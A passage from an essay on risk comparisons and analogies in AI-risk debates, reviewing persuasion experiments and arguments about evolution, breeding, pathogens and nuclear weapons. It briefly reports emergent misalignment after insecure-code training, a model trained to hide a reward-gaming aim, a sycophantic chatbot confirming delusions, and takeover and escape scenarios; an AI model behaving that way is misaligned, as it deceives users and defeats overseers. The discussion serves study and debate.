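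Researchers soon tested the ranking. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups to judge the manual's examples of the 14 kinds of comparison. They found no correlation between how acceptable people found the examples and what the manual had predicted. Two of the manual's authors replied, with Nancy Kraus, that people had rated the unrelated comparison surprisingly well, perhaps because the example was offered only to put the risk in context and didn't tell anyone to accept it. They also pointed out that the test had described a calm community, and they expected an angry one to like such comparisons less.

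*What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) reported an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in a case against a company accused of exposing a school to asbestos. All of them learned that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. Of those who heard nothing more, 54 per cent found the company guilty. A second group also saw a table of larger risks, such as 11 in a million from eating peanut butter every day, and heard an expert for the company say that he would send his own family to the school. Only 30 per cent of them found it guilty. A third group received the same table and testimony, then heard another expert answer that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable, especially for children who have no choice about it. Of this group, 52 per cent found the company guilty.

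Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, ran the test that the critics had asked for. In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), he gave more than 200 residents either the calm story or one about a dispute over a local factory. The ranking didn't predict which comparisons they preferred with either story. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), he added a sentence saying that the factory's risks should therefore be acceptable, and people didn't rate the comparisons any worse. The comparisons also didn't significantly lower people's estimates of the risk.

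Sandman accepts that research hasn't supported everything in the manual, but he stands by its advice about the worst comparisons, especially when people are outraged. In his favor, the focus groups in Johnson (2003), *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, objected to comparisons with smoking or driving, and reading about an angry town is not the same as sitting in a meeting there. But the ranking has failed every test of whether it predicts what audiences will accept.

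None of these experiments shows whether a comparison is sound. People may welcome a misleading comparison, and the jurors turned against one that was roughly right about the size of the risk. Asbestos in a school harms each person separately, so the yearly or lifetime chance of death is a fair way to measure its risk. The second expert's main objection was about who should have to bear that risk, and it would apply however small the risk was.

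### When an everyday death rate is the right comparison

For rare, separate accidents, these comparisons can correct a mistaken fear. Calman and Royston give a yearly chance of death of 1 in 8,000 for road accidents and 1 in 10 million for lightning, so the roads are

10,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1,250

times as dangerous. Someone who is nervous of storms and careless about seat belts would do well to know this. Misplaced fear can itself be deadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result.

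Terrorism is a harder case. Lawfare, a website about national security, criticises the habit of pointing out after each attack that more people die from falls in the bathtub, but it acknowledges that the political scientist John Mueller thinks the reasoning is sound. Taleb objects that terrorism kills few people partly because governments work so hard to prevent it, whereas bathtubs would be no more dangerous without such efforts. But an attack with guns or ordinary bombs is more like a plane crash than an epidemic, because there is a limit to how many people it can kill. Mueller's comparison is reasonable for attacks of that kind, provided that he allows for what prevention achieves, but it would not be reasonable for an attack with a contagious disease.

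Harms from AI can also be either independent or linked. If a driverless car hits a cyclist because of a worn sensor, other cyclists are in no more danger than before, and it makes sense to use accident rates to compare such cars with human drivers. If the cause is a faulty update that every car received that morning, the accidents are linked. The sort of AI catastrophe people warn about would be linked too, so the small number of deaths from AI to date is weak evidence that it won't happen.

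But linked harms don't make a catastrophe likely. The lack of deaths from Hazard B was compatible with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and it would be equally compatible with 1 in a billion. In that case B would kill an average of

100,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.1

people a year, or one every ten years, and the country might save more lives by making its ladders safer. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher needs evidence about how B would happen.

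## Evolution, pathogens and nuclear weapons: comparisons used to warn

People who warn about AI rely on comparisons at least as much as sceptics do. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, listed ten such comparisons. Geoffrey Hinton had likened AI to nuclear weapons, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had invoked the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Stuart Russell had said that building AI was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves.

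Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea. But he complains that people mistake them for arguments, often because the speaker intended them that way, and come away with a detailed picture of future AI that nobody has shown to be accurate.

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison shows a well-treated AI could turn out to be dangerous. But it doesn't show that this is likely, because someone arguing the opposite could cite the retriever.

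A chimpanzee raised in a house stays dangerous because a kind upbringing doesn't remove what it inherited. A retriever is gentle largely because breeders chose gentle ancestors. Training an AI is something like both breeding an animal and raising it, so neither example shows how the training will turn out. One commenter defended the chimpanzee comparison as an answer to people who assume that an AI will be good if we treat it like a child. It works well for that purpose because it shows that good treatment isn't always enough.

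Barnett then described the future he expects, in which AIs are born into our society and people shape them to fill human roles. A reader objected that this makes AIs sound like children, and so suggests that they will turn out fine, as children usually do. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate his view, not to argue for it, and he added a note saying so. Still, it is hard to describe future AI systems without comparing them to existing things.

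Another commenter thought it pointless to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a retriever overall. Shakespeare could compare a person to a summer's day although the two have very little in common. A comparison should be judged by whether the source and target share the feature that the speaker's point depends on, as Bartha's conditions also require.

### Evolution and selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use evolution to argue that training won't give AI the aims its makers want. They set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise but call the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. It runs roughly like this:

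1. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. It gave people desires that used to have this effect, such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, and not a desire to leave as many descendants as possible.
3. Once people had the means, they satisfied these desires with sucralose and contraception.
4. Training favours whatever makes an AI score well.
5. Therefore a trained AI will probably want things that merely went along with high scores, and will pursue them in unwelcome ways once it has the means.

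In the Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the conclusion as saying that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want when they are far more powerful, since nobody could have predicted ice cream from natural selection. That is a weaker claim than step 5. To conclude that unpredictable wants would lead to disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think that most of the wants an AI might end up with would be bad for people.

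The comparison between evolution and training depends on both having the same limitation. A process that selects for behaviour can't distinguish between two systems that behave alike in every situation it covers, even if they want different things.

There is some evidence that training, like evolution, can produce behaviour that stops serving its original purpose when conditions change. In 2021 researchers trained a program to play a simple video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. The program made this mistake much less often when they had moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels.

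The second result matters because developers can choose the situations a system is trained on. Suppose a wrong aim would reveal itself in 2 per cent of them. The chance that it stays hidden through 200 is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 per cent. But if the revealing situations can't arise in training, for instance because they require the system to have real power, adding more tests of the same kind does nothing.

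Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* Barnett relies on, rejects the comparison at step 3. He argues that each person learns from the world she grows up in, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then moved to the modern one. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two systems trained on different data, and we should expect them to behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people still find much the same experiences rewarding as their ancestors did, such as the taste of sugar. On this reading the analogy survives, but it is about inherited tastes and is less informative about how an already trained mind would behave in a new environment.

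Other critics say selective breeding is a closer comparison. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that carefully breeding people for friendliness and obedience would quite likely produce friendly, obedient descendants. He thought the method might eventually fail, but only once the descendants' abilities were far beyond those of people today.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs as its example. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Over some ten thousand years of living with people, dogs came to release more oxytocin at the sight of a human face and to have less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. The essay argues that training should work even better, because breeders have to wait for a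 lucky mutation, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network after each batch of examples. A language model can also describe quite well what people would want from a dog, a concept that a dog's genes don't contain.

The essay acknowledges limits to this argument. If dogs were superintelligent, they might replace us with better owners. A model that understands what people want may not be motivated by it, and developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, as when they train a chatbot to please its users and it confirms their delusions.

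Yudkowsky praised the post in which Christiano suggested breeding, but a reader who looked for an answer to this point in the book's online material found none. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking only for himself, then answered that tigers are bright orange because deer and other prey can't tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from deer but left them conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Training may likewise shape only what developers check and leave the rest to chance. He added that bulldog breeders knew exactly what they wanted and still got dogs that struggle to breathe.

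A critic who also considers AI extremely dangerous objected to part of this reply. The staff member had stressed how many different systems could pass the same tests. The critic answered that gradient descent doesn't pick one of them at random, because it strongly favours simple solutions. The staff member would therefore need to explain why the simplest system that passes would be dangerous.

Dogs are also weak evidence about the case people fear most, AI that is more capable than humans. No breed has ever become more capable than its owners, so nobody knows how such a dog would behave. Evolution does offer a case in which a species, humans, gained enormous power and then satisfied its desires in new ways, but it is a single case and nobody directed the process.

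Training can go wrong in ways that none of these sources would suggest. In 2025 researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. This didn't happen when the training requests said the code was for a security class. The essay on selective breeding mentions this effect, called emergent misalignment, and notes that people's values don't usually change so drastically after a few rewards. It concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on AI itself.

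### Pathogens

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus, which becomes harder and harder to contain once it gets out. Each copy makes more copies without anyone's help, so a delay of a few days can make the problem many times larger. Robert Morris's 1988 program showed that software can do this, but it was tiny, and the two kinds of computer it could infect were common on the network. A large AI model needs powerful, expensive computers, which it would have to rent or steal before it could spread. That may be possible, but it would be slower than the spread of a biological virus.

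*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between the two dangers matter more than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, politics and the courts. Countries have spent decades preparing for epidemics and have banned biological weapons, while plans for dealing with AI are mostly theoretical. Laboratory safety rules also largely work when people follow them, and researchers have a personal reason to do so because they could be the first to fall ill.

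One reader objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and another that no immunologist would call the immune system well understood. The author replied to the second that immunologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out, such as laboratory tests and trials. Nobody has an equally good way to show that an AI is safe before releasing it.

One of the essay's contrasts has also weakened. The essay says that no official body receives reports of AI incidents, but the European Union and California now require developers of the most powerful models to report serious ones.

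If the differences are real, most of them make AI look worse than disease. They are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a warning, though they do give lawmakers cause to doubt that biosafety rules would work if copied into AI law. The author mainly objects to drawing policy from the comparison, as in the claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

Some readers defended the comparison as a way to teach. One said that one sentence making the comparison was the fastest way he knew to explain AI risk to a complete beginner, and that its first four words conveyed perhaps 30 per cent of the case. Another suggested telling people that hobbyists should be free to invent programming languages but not viruses, and then explaining why AI is more like a virus. The author thinks that shortcuts aimed at the public do more harm than good, but accepts comparisons that name the shared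 feature, for example that AI, like Covid-19, grows exponentially and so needs early action. A beginner who hears only that AI is like a virus may conclude that early action is needed or that well-run laboratories already have AI under control.

### Nuclear weapons

Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons is about rivalry between states. He said that everybody loses if there is a nuclear war, and that the same goes for AI taking over. He wants rivals to see that they have a common interest in preventing an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear war.

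For this to carry over, winning the race has to be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. In a nuclear war it would be, because the other side can retaliate after being hit. With AI, it would be true only if the winner's own system escaped its control, and governments don't agree on how likely that is. Suppose a government values being first at 10 and a takeover at −100, and gives a takeover a probability *p*. The expected value of racing is

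10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is above zero whenever *p* is less than about 9 per cent. A government that thinks the risk is 1 per cent will want to race, even if it fully agrees with Hinton about how terrible a takeover would be. If it also fears that a rival will get there first, it will accept a higher risk.

Arms control offers a second lesson, about verification. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. Inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and hard to make. The same is partly true of the equipment used to train the most capable AI models. Training them takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could probably track most of the chips. It is less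 clear whether inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for.

The comparison breaks down once somebody has trained a model. Nobody can duplicate a warhead without more uranium or plutonium, but a model is a file. One with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up

10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bytes,

or two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a person could carry in a pocket. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up and know that it is gone. If they watch someone delete a model, there may be another copy elsewhere, although whoever has it still needs powerful computers to run it.

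The other large difference is that civilian uses of uranium are easier to separate from weapons than harmless uses of AI are from harmful ones. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can check which kind a plant is making. AI has no comparable threshold. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help a criminal find them in someone else's, and millions of people use the same model to write emails.

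Making Science Public (2024), a blog about the language of science, quotes a critic who says rules modelled on nuclear regulation would not stop people from building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition. LeCun used his pencil magnate to make the same complaint. The complaint is most convincing for models that people can already download and least convincing for the largest training runs, which for now depend on equipment that governments could monitor.

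### Corporations, for and against

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to corporations to argue against fear of AI, though others use the same comparison to justify that fear. In an essay for BuzzFeed, Chiang noted that the feared superintelligence, which pursues its goal whatever the consequences, sounds much like modern capitalism. He suggested that technology billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", imagining AI this way because they behave this way themselves.

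Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander accepts the resemblance and thinks it has a real cause, since corporations and AI can both pursue a simple target while ignoring most of what people care about. The people at Facebook know that friendships away from the screen are valuable, he says, but the company has no incentive to act on it. If so, corporations show that this can happen, which is hardly a reason to think it can't happen with AI. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concludes that nobody will ever build one.

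Alexander also distrusts explaining a belief by the character of the people who hold it, because anyone can do this to any belief. He parodies the method by claiming that Einstein pictured outer space as full of stars that suck in everything around them because he was himself a superstar who helped science departments take money from the humanities. Besides, Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Yudkowsky worried about AI before the billionaires did.

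Several commenters thought Chiang's essay was really about the dangers of capitalism and that Alexander had misread it. They have a point, since Chiang could be right about capitalism whatever happens with AI. But he also said that people could imagine superintelligence in almost any form with equal justification, including a mathematician who only proves theorems. Alexander's complaint applies to that claim about AI, because a remark about billionaires doesn't show which forms of superintelligence are likely.

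Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict what faster AI will do. That history can also reassure people, because companies have existed for centuries without destroying humanity. This is partly because companies depend on employees, who can refuse orders or report the company, and partly because courts can punish them. Anyone who makes this comparison needs to say which of these restraints would apply to an AI. An AI that no longer needed human workers would not be restrained by them, and it might be hard to punish.

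### How comparisons steer policy

Comparisons can influence laws even when nobody offers them as arguments. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 ways of describing AI and sorted them by what they describe. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) lists several later attempts to sort such descriptions, one of them based on conversations with language models.

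| What the comparison describes | An example | What it directs policymakers towards |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A product | Product safety rules |
| How it works | Autocomplete | Bias, and limits to what AI can do |
| How people relate to it | An animal | Owners' liability, perhaps protection from cruelty |
| How people use it | A nuclear weapon | Races between states, and the spread of the technology |
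| Its side effects | A pollutant | The quality of information online |

Maas thinks metaphors affect policy at five stages: what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame them, and how courts apply the law. For more than a decade the American military described the internet as a "space" to fight in, like land, sea and air. He says this helped bring about a separate Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, since a country with so many networks to defend might have created the command anyway.

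The effect is easier to see in court, where judges often decide new cases by comparing them to old ones. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker may share some of that protection, but if the chatbot creates its own content, the maker may be liable for its false statements.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's view that none of these descriptions is strictly right or wrong, and that policymakers should choose among them carefully. This is sensible advice about where to direct attention, but some comparisons contain claims that can be false. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Their opponents compared the programs to an inspector who measures every painting and keeps only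 the measurements. Which comparison is better depends largely on what the programs store, which engineers can investigate.

### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) suggests that warnings about AI and dismissals of them differ in more than their metaphors. A dispute over metaphors alone would be hard to settle. The study used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. It then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else.

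| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests therefore disagreed much more about causes and forecasts, and less about present facts and values, than the contents of their arguments would suggest. Guests on a technology podcast aren't typical of the public, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't test whether the models classified the disagreements correctly.

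Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute about existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tend to see it as something that grows in ways nobody foresees. Comparing AI to a toaster fits the first view and comparing it to natural selection fits the second, so an analogy often just restates what the speaker already believes about causes.

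In one of their examples, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, but nobody has found a similar law that rules out safe software. Yampolskiy also gives reasons that don't depend on the comparison, including that mathematical checks on a program can never give complete certainty, especially if the program modifies itself. LeCun, his opponent in the example, expects AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. Spam filters let some messages through, which is acceptable with spam. So the two men disagree partly about whether people could recover from a failure, and it would be more useful to argue about that than about machines or spam.

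### Explaining and guessing

Most of Barnett's critics said that people can't think or explain anything without analogies, and few defended analogies as proof. Even someone who says that AI runs on computer chips relies on what listeners already know about other things that run on chips, and some of that knowledge will mislead them.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* recommends using analogies to show that a property exists. Someone who has never considered that a technology might do more harm than good can see from cigarettes that this is possible. The example doesn't show that AI is such a technology, and the essay refers readers to Barnett's post on the problems with assuming it does.

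Analogies can also supply hypotheses, as the comparison with morphine did for Schaumann. One commenter proposed treating an analogy as the start of an investigation. If aligning an AI seems like steering a rocket, a researcher can ask which assumptions rocket engineers make and whether they hold for AI. An assumption that fails for AI shows where a different theory is needed.

The orange tiger comparison suggests that a system could pass every test and still have a trait that its makers can't see. In 2025 a group at Anthropic tried a version of this by deliberately training a model to have a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the aim.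 The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Since the researchers had planted the aim, the experiment doesn't show how often training produces one by accident.

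## What experiments show about comparisons and persuasion

Nobody can tell how a comparison will affect an audience just by examining its logic, because people can find a bad comparison persuasive or a sound one annoying. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on these effects for decades. Most are about analogies or metaphors in general, and only a few deal with mocking comparisons.

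### Ridicule and the person who uses it

Whaley and Holloway (1996), in *"Rebuttal" analogy*, gave mocking comparisons their academic name. A rebuttal analogy answers an opponent by comparing their proposal to something foolish. In 1988, for example, the Reagan administration was considering a request for military aid in case a cease-fire in Nicaragua broke down. Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, said this was like discussing the terms of a divorce during the wedding.

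Whaley and Holloway argue that such a remark both disputes a claim and attacks the person who made it. Wright's remark made the plan look self-defeating and its author, Secretary of State George Shultz, look like a fool. In *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, Whaley adds that the person attacked is usually absent. Since more respected ways of arguing are available, he thinks people choose this form mainly for the attack. But rebuttal analogies are also short and easy to remember, so a speaker may choose one without meaning to insult anybody. They can also be poor arguments: plenty of couples settle the terms of a divorce shortly before the wedding, in a prenuptial agreement.

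The experiments suggest that ridicule makes people think less of the speaker. In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), each participant read one of four messages, either with a rebuttal analogy or with the same argument made without one. People who read the analogy thought the speaker less ethical and less competent. Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, used the same design and found that the analogy made the speaker less likable but made no significant difference to readers' attitudes.

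Using the analogy therefore hurt the speakers and brought them no measurable benefit. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small benefit, though. Both experiments also compared the analogy with a plain version of the same argument, so they can't show whether using the analogy is better than saying nothing. Nor do they address another likely reason for using ridicule, which is to entertain people who already agree. Someone who shares Andreessen's view of AI may enjoy the line about the toaster and pass it on, even if it puts off everyone else.

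Three experiments in Colston's *The pragmatic functions of rebuttal analogy* (1999) support the idea that speakers can adjust how strongly they argue and how strongly they attack by choosing a more or less ironic analogy. The paper gives the example of comparing people who burn fossil fuels when they could develop solar power to people who volunteer to urinate in their own drinking water. The comparison is ironic because anyone who did this would be deliberately spoiling something they need.

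Humour doesn't always count against the person who uses it. In *Wit meets wisdom*, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues tested jokes that scientists might post about AI on Twitter. Some were satirical, some treated AI as if it were human, and some did both. Those that did both amused people most, and people who were more amused also tended to find the scientist more likable. This may be partly because people laugh more readily at jokes by someone they like. The experiment also tested scientists being funny, which is not quite the same as making a particular opponent look stupid.

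### How people find an analogy, and what it hides

Someone has to think of a comparison before it can persuade anybody. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

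Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Others read a story in which the general also sends small groups down different roads, but for a parade meant to impress a dictator.

| What people had | Hint to use a story? | Share who found the solution |
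|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated ones | Yes | 92% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated ones | No | 20% |
| Fortress story, memorised alone | No | 41% |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 143 undergraduates, the next two from one with 27 people, and the last from a group of 17. People given the hint were told only that a story might help, not how. Both groups in the 27-person experiment remembered the fortress story about equally well, but those without the hint mostly didn't connect it with the tumour. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

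In a debate, the speaker gives the hint by naming the source of the analogy. Listeners who would never have thought of Mars when reading about AI can easily apply the comparison once Ng mentions it. But Gick and Holyoak also found that a good analogy led people to propose fewer other solutions. People given no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions besides the one with several rays, while those who had read the fortress story proposed 1.17. Of the people given no story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 per cent of those who had read the story. A comparison with Mars may similarly lead people to think about how far away the danger is and forget to ask how long preparation would take.

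An analogy can also suggest a solution that doesn't work. In another of the experiments, people had to solve the general's problem themselves, and many proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of the 24 who did, 10 then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This wouldn't work because the healthy tissue in the ray's path would receive the same treatment as the tumour. Participants had been asked to report every idea, even ones they rejected, so some of the 10 may have realised that it wouldn't work.

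Dedre Gentner's research helps to explain why people miss good analogies. In experiments published with Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in 1993, people read a set of stories and returned about a week later to read some new ones. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In one new story, a country is attacked with badly aimed missiles, which miss. It offers to sell the attacker computers, and the attacker promises peace. In another, an eagle gives a hunter her feathers and is later killed by an arrow that carries them.

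The eagle story was much more likely to remind people of the hawk story, since both have a bird, a hunter and feathers. But when people judged whether one story would support conclusions about the other, they preferred the story about the country with computers, where the same events lead to the same result. People were reminded of a story largely by its surface likeness, even though they judged whether a comparison was sound by shared structure.

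This may be one reason people so often compare AI to household appliances. AI is a machine, and machines remind people of other machines. The first comparison that comes to mind is therefore not especially likely to be good, though people can often recognise a better one if somebody shows it to them.

People are better at looking past surface resemblance when they set out to make an analogy than when they wait to be reminded of one. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people for analogies to support one side of a debate about Canada's public finances, and most of the answers came from outside politics and economics. Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars similarly looks nothing like AI, and he presumably chose it because it has the structure he wanted, a danger too distant to work on.

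Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising too far from one puzzle and a few stories. Their puzzle also had a correct answer that people could recognise once they found it, but people who hear that AI is like a toaster or a virus can't check the comparison that way.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Maas's idea that a description of AI can steer policymakers is hard to test on governments, but psychologists have tested something similar on ordinary readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half of them read a version that described crime as a beast, and the other half read one that described it as a virus. The researchers had first asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it, and to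 find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

In the first experiment, 485 students read a report that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend catching and jailing criminals, and those who read about a virus were more likely to recommend reducing poverty and improving schools. In the second, with 347 people recruited online, the two versions of the report differed by a single word. About 70 per cent of the beast group proposed some form of law enforcement, compared with about 55 per cent of the virus group. Nearly everybody said that the crime figures, which were the same in both versions, had influenced them most.

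In the third experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor. Which word they were given made no difference to their proposals, so the words seem to matter only when they describe crime. In the last two experiments, people chose which aspect of the city to investigate. The metaphor influenced their choice when it opened the report but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. That is plausible, but each experiment had fewer than 200 people, so finding an effect in only one of them is weak evidence that position matters.

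In the same researchers' 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. The metaphor influenced even those who couldn't remember it afterwards.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments based on the 2013 study and found no effect of the metaphor. The original studies had described crime only as a beast or a virus, so they added a neutral report that called it a "problem". The rest of the original text also contained many related metaphors, such as a city whose defence systems had weakened, so they wrote a version without these. In two of the experiments they asked people's opinions both before and after the report, and found that reading it made people favour enforcement more, whichever word it used for crime.

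Failing to find an effect is informative only if the experiment would probably have found one. Steen and colleagues calculated that each of their first three experiments had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but only a 27 or 28 per cent chance of detecting a small one. The chance that all three would miss a small effect was therefore

0.73 × 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.38,

which is much too high to rule one out. They made the fourth experiment large enough to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, which reduces the chance that all four would miss it to about

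0.38 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08.

So the one-word metaphor probably has very little effect, if any, on which policies people choose from a list, at least with these texts. It could have a larger effect on the proposals people write themselves, which Steen and colleagues didn't test.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated their earlier experiments and found the effect again. They also compared the new results with their data from 2008 to 2011 and argued that public opinion about crime had changed in the meantime, which makes studies from different years harder to compare. The replication would be more convincing if independent researchers had done it.

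Reviews of many studies suggest that metaphors have a real but small advantage. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and persuading people. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's attitudes that the metaphor accounts for:

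0.07² ≈ 0.005,

or half of one per cent. The advantage was larger for fresh metaphors, and for those that came early in the message. A 2018 update by Stephanie Van Stee also found a small advantage.

The metaphors in all this research are more like comparing AI with a pathogen or a nuclear weapon than with a toaster. Calling crime a beast or a virus implies that it is serious, and the two metaphors differ only in what they suggest people should do about it. An absurd comparison, by contrast, is meant to persuade people that they don't need to do anything.

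### Metaphors for AI

Researchers have only recently begun to study metaphors for AI in the same way. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from Americans who were asked for their own metaphors for AI and how much they trusted it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were more reluctant to use it, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Metaphors that made AI seem human became more common over the year.

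The survey can't show that the metaphors caused trust or distrust. An illustrator who believes AI companies took her pictures, for example, will probably call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Adding the most common metaphors to the analysis also explained only 2 or 3 per cent more of the variation in people's trust in AI and willingness to use it.

To separate cause from effect, researchers have to choose which metaphor people read. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), 954 people read descriptions of invented AI products. Some descriptions made the products sound like people, for instance by saying that they think or communicate, and others avoided such language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products that were made to sound human, though results varied with the product and the kind of language.

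A metaphor can also set expectations that a product fails to meet. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people use a chat assistant that was secretly operated by a person. Some of the metaphors they used to introduce it made it sound expert, and others, such as "toddler", made it sound inexperienced. People who expected little rated it more highly afterwards, although it performed equally well in every case. In a separate study, people were more eager to try an assistant that sounded competent. If low expectations have the same effect in arguments about AI, a sceptic who calls AI a toaster may make its later successes look more impressive.

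None of these experiments tested an absurd comparison about AI. They mostly measured trust, liking or willingness to use a product, so we can learn little from them about whether a comparison affects support for regulation or fear of a catastrophe. Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give one group a sceptical argument with the toaster comparison, a second group the same argument without it, and a third group nothing to read, then ask everyone how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they think of the speaker. Another group could read the argument with a serious comparison, to separate the effect of ridicule from the effect of having an analogy at all.

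Even that experiment would differ from a public debate. In most of this research, students or paid online volunteers read one short text by a stranger and answered questions a few minutes later. Ng has repeated his comparison for years to audiences who know who he is, which could make it more persuasive than the texts tested in a laboratory. But his listeners also hear from people who disagree with him. When mock jurors heard an expert compare asbestos with peanut butter, a reply from a second expert removed nearly all of the comparison's effect.
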